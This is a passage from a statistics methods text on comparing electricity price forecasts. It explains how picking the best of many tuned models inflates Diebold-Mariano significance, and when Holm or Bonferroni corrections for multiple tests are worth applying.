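Drachal describes the test as one for non-nested models. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, extend the Giacomini-White test to several forecasters. Their test allows nested models and some changes in the market, and it can also check whether the forecasters are equally good given what was known beforehand. A related procedure, applied to stock market volatility, detected abrupt changes in the set of best forecasters on some dates, including the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, which a single confidence set for the whole test period would miss.

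### Choosing the winner before testing it

All these methods assume that the researcher counts every forecaster tried. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a network on the test year, keeps the one with the lowest CRPS, and tests only that version against a benchmark. If all ten are exactly as good as the benchmark, and the losses have equal variances and correlations, the selected version will significantly beat the benchmark in a one-sided test at the 5% level about 25% of the time. With 50 versions, this rises to 47%.

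The best-scoring version's measured advantage will also be too large. With ten versions and no true advantage, its DM statistic averages about 1.1 in its favour. Correcting for the pairs in the published matrix doesn't help, because the other nine versions aren't in it.

The best solution is to choose the inputs, hyperparameters and training window on earlier data and use the test period only once. If that is no longer possible, the researcher can include every version in the reality check or test the winner on new data. Hansen and Timmermann add that a good out-of-sample result is more likely to be due to luck if the model fits the estimation data poorly, and recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results.

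Fixing the main comparisons in advance also makes it easier to detect real differences. If an advantage is large enough to give a DM statistic of 3 on average, a single two-sided test at the 5% level detects it 85% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for the nine comparisons of one new model with its competitors lowers this to 59%, and a correction for all 45 pairs lowers it to 40%.

### When to correct

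Ning and Zhu (October 2026) are among the few electricity researchers who correct for multiple tests. They named five main comparisons, three for forecasts that use grid operator notices and two for forecasts that use news, and applied Holm's procedure to each group separately. They also used a fixed model configuration from earlier work instead of tuning one. Their overview table covers eleven related studies, nine of them about electricity. It lists a correction for only one, a study of exchange rates.

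For the notices, all three p-values were below 0.001 before and after the correction. For the news, the correction raised the p-value for Fields from 0.043 to 0.086, so its higher error was no longer significant. Applying Holm to the p-values with seven Newey-West lags would have given 0.32.

The result of a correction for multiple testing depends on which tests it covers. The table of news results for a single training seed contains eleven p-values. If Holm's procedure covered them all, only the two comparisons won by LEAR would remain significant, and the improvement from adding article counts, with a p-value of 0.017, would not. Averaging the forecasts over three seeds, however, gave a p-value of 0.004 for the article counts, which remains significant when Holm's procedure covers the five news comparisons reported for the averaged forecasts. That finding is therefore reasonably safe, but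 readers need to know how many tests there were to judge this.

There is a good case for leaving an exploratory matrix uncorrected. Different readers care about different pairs, and someone choosing between two particular models needs only one comparison. It would be odd if the evidence on those two became weaker because the study included five more benchmarks. Corrections also make the tests more likely to miss a useful improvement. And since two different forecasters almost never have exactly equal expected losses, guarding against false rejections of that null hypothesis across 45 tests may not be worth much.

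This argument fails when authors search the matrix for significant cells and present those as their findings. A sensible compromise is to correct the few comparisons that support the main claims, leave the rest uncorrected, and state how many forecasters were compared, including any left out of the matrix. The matrix should also contain the DM statistics, or p-values with enough digits, so that readers can apply their own corrections. They can't do this with a heat map that only shows whether each p-value is below 0.10.
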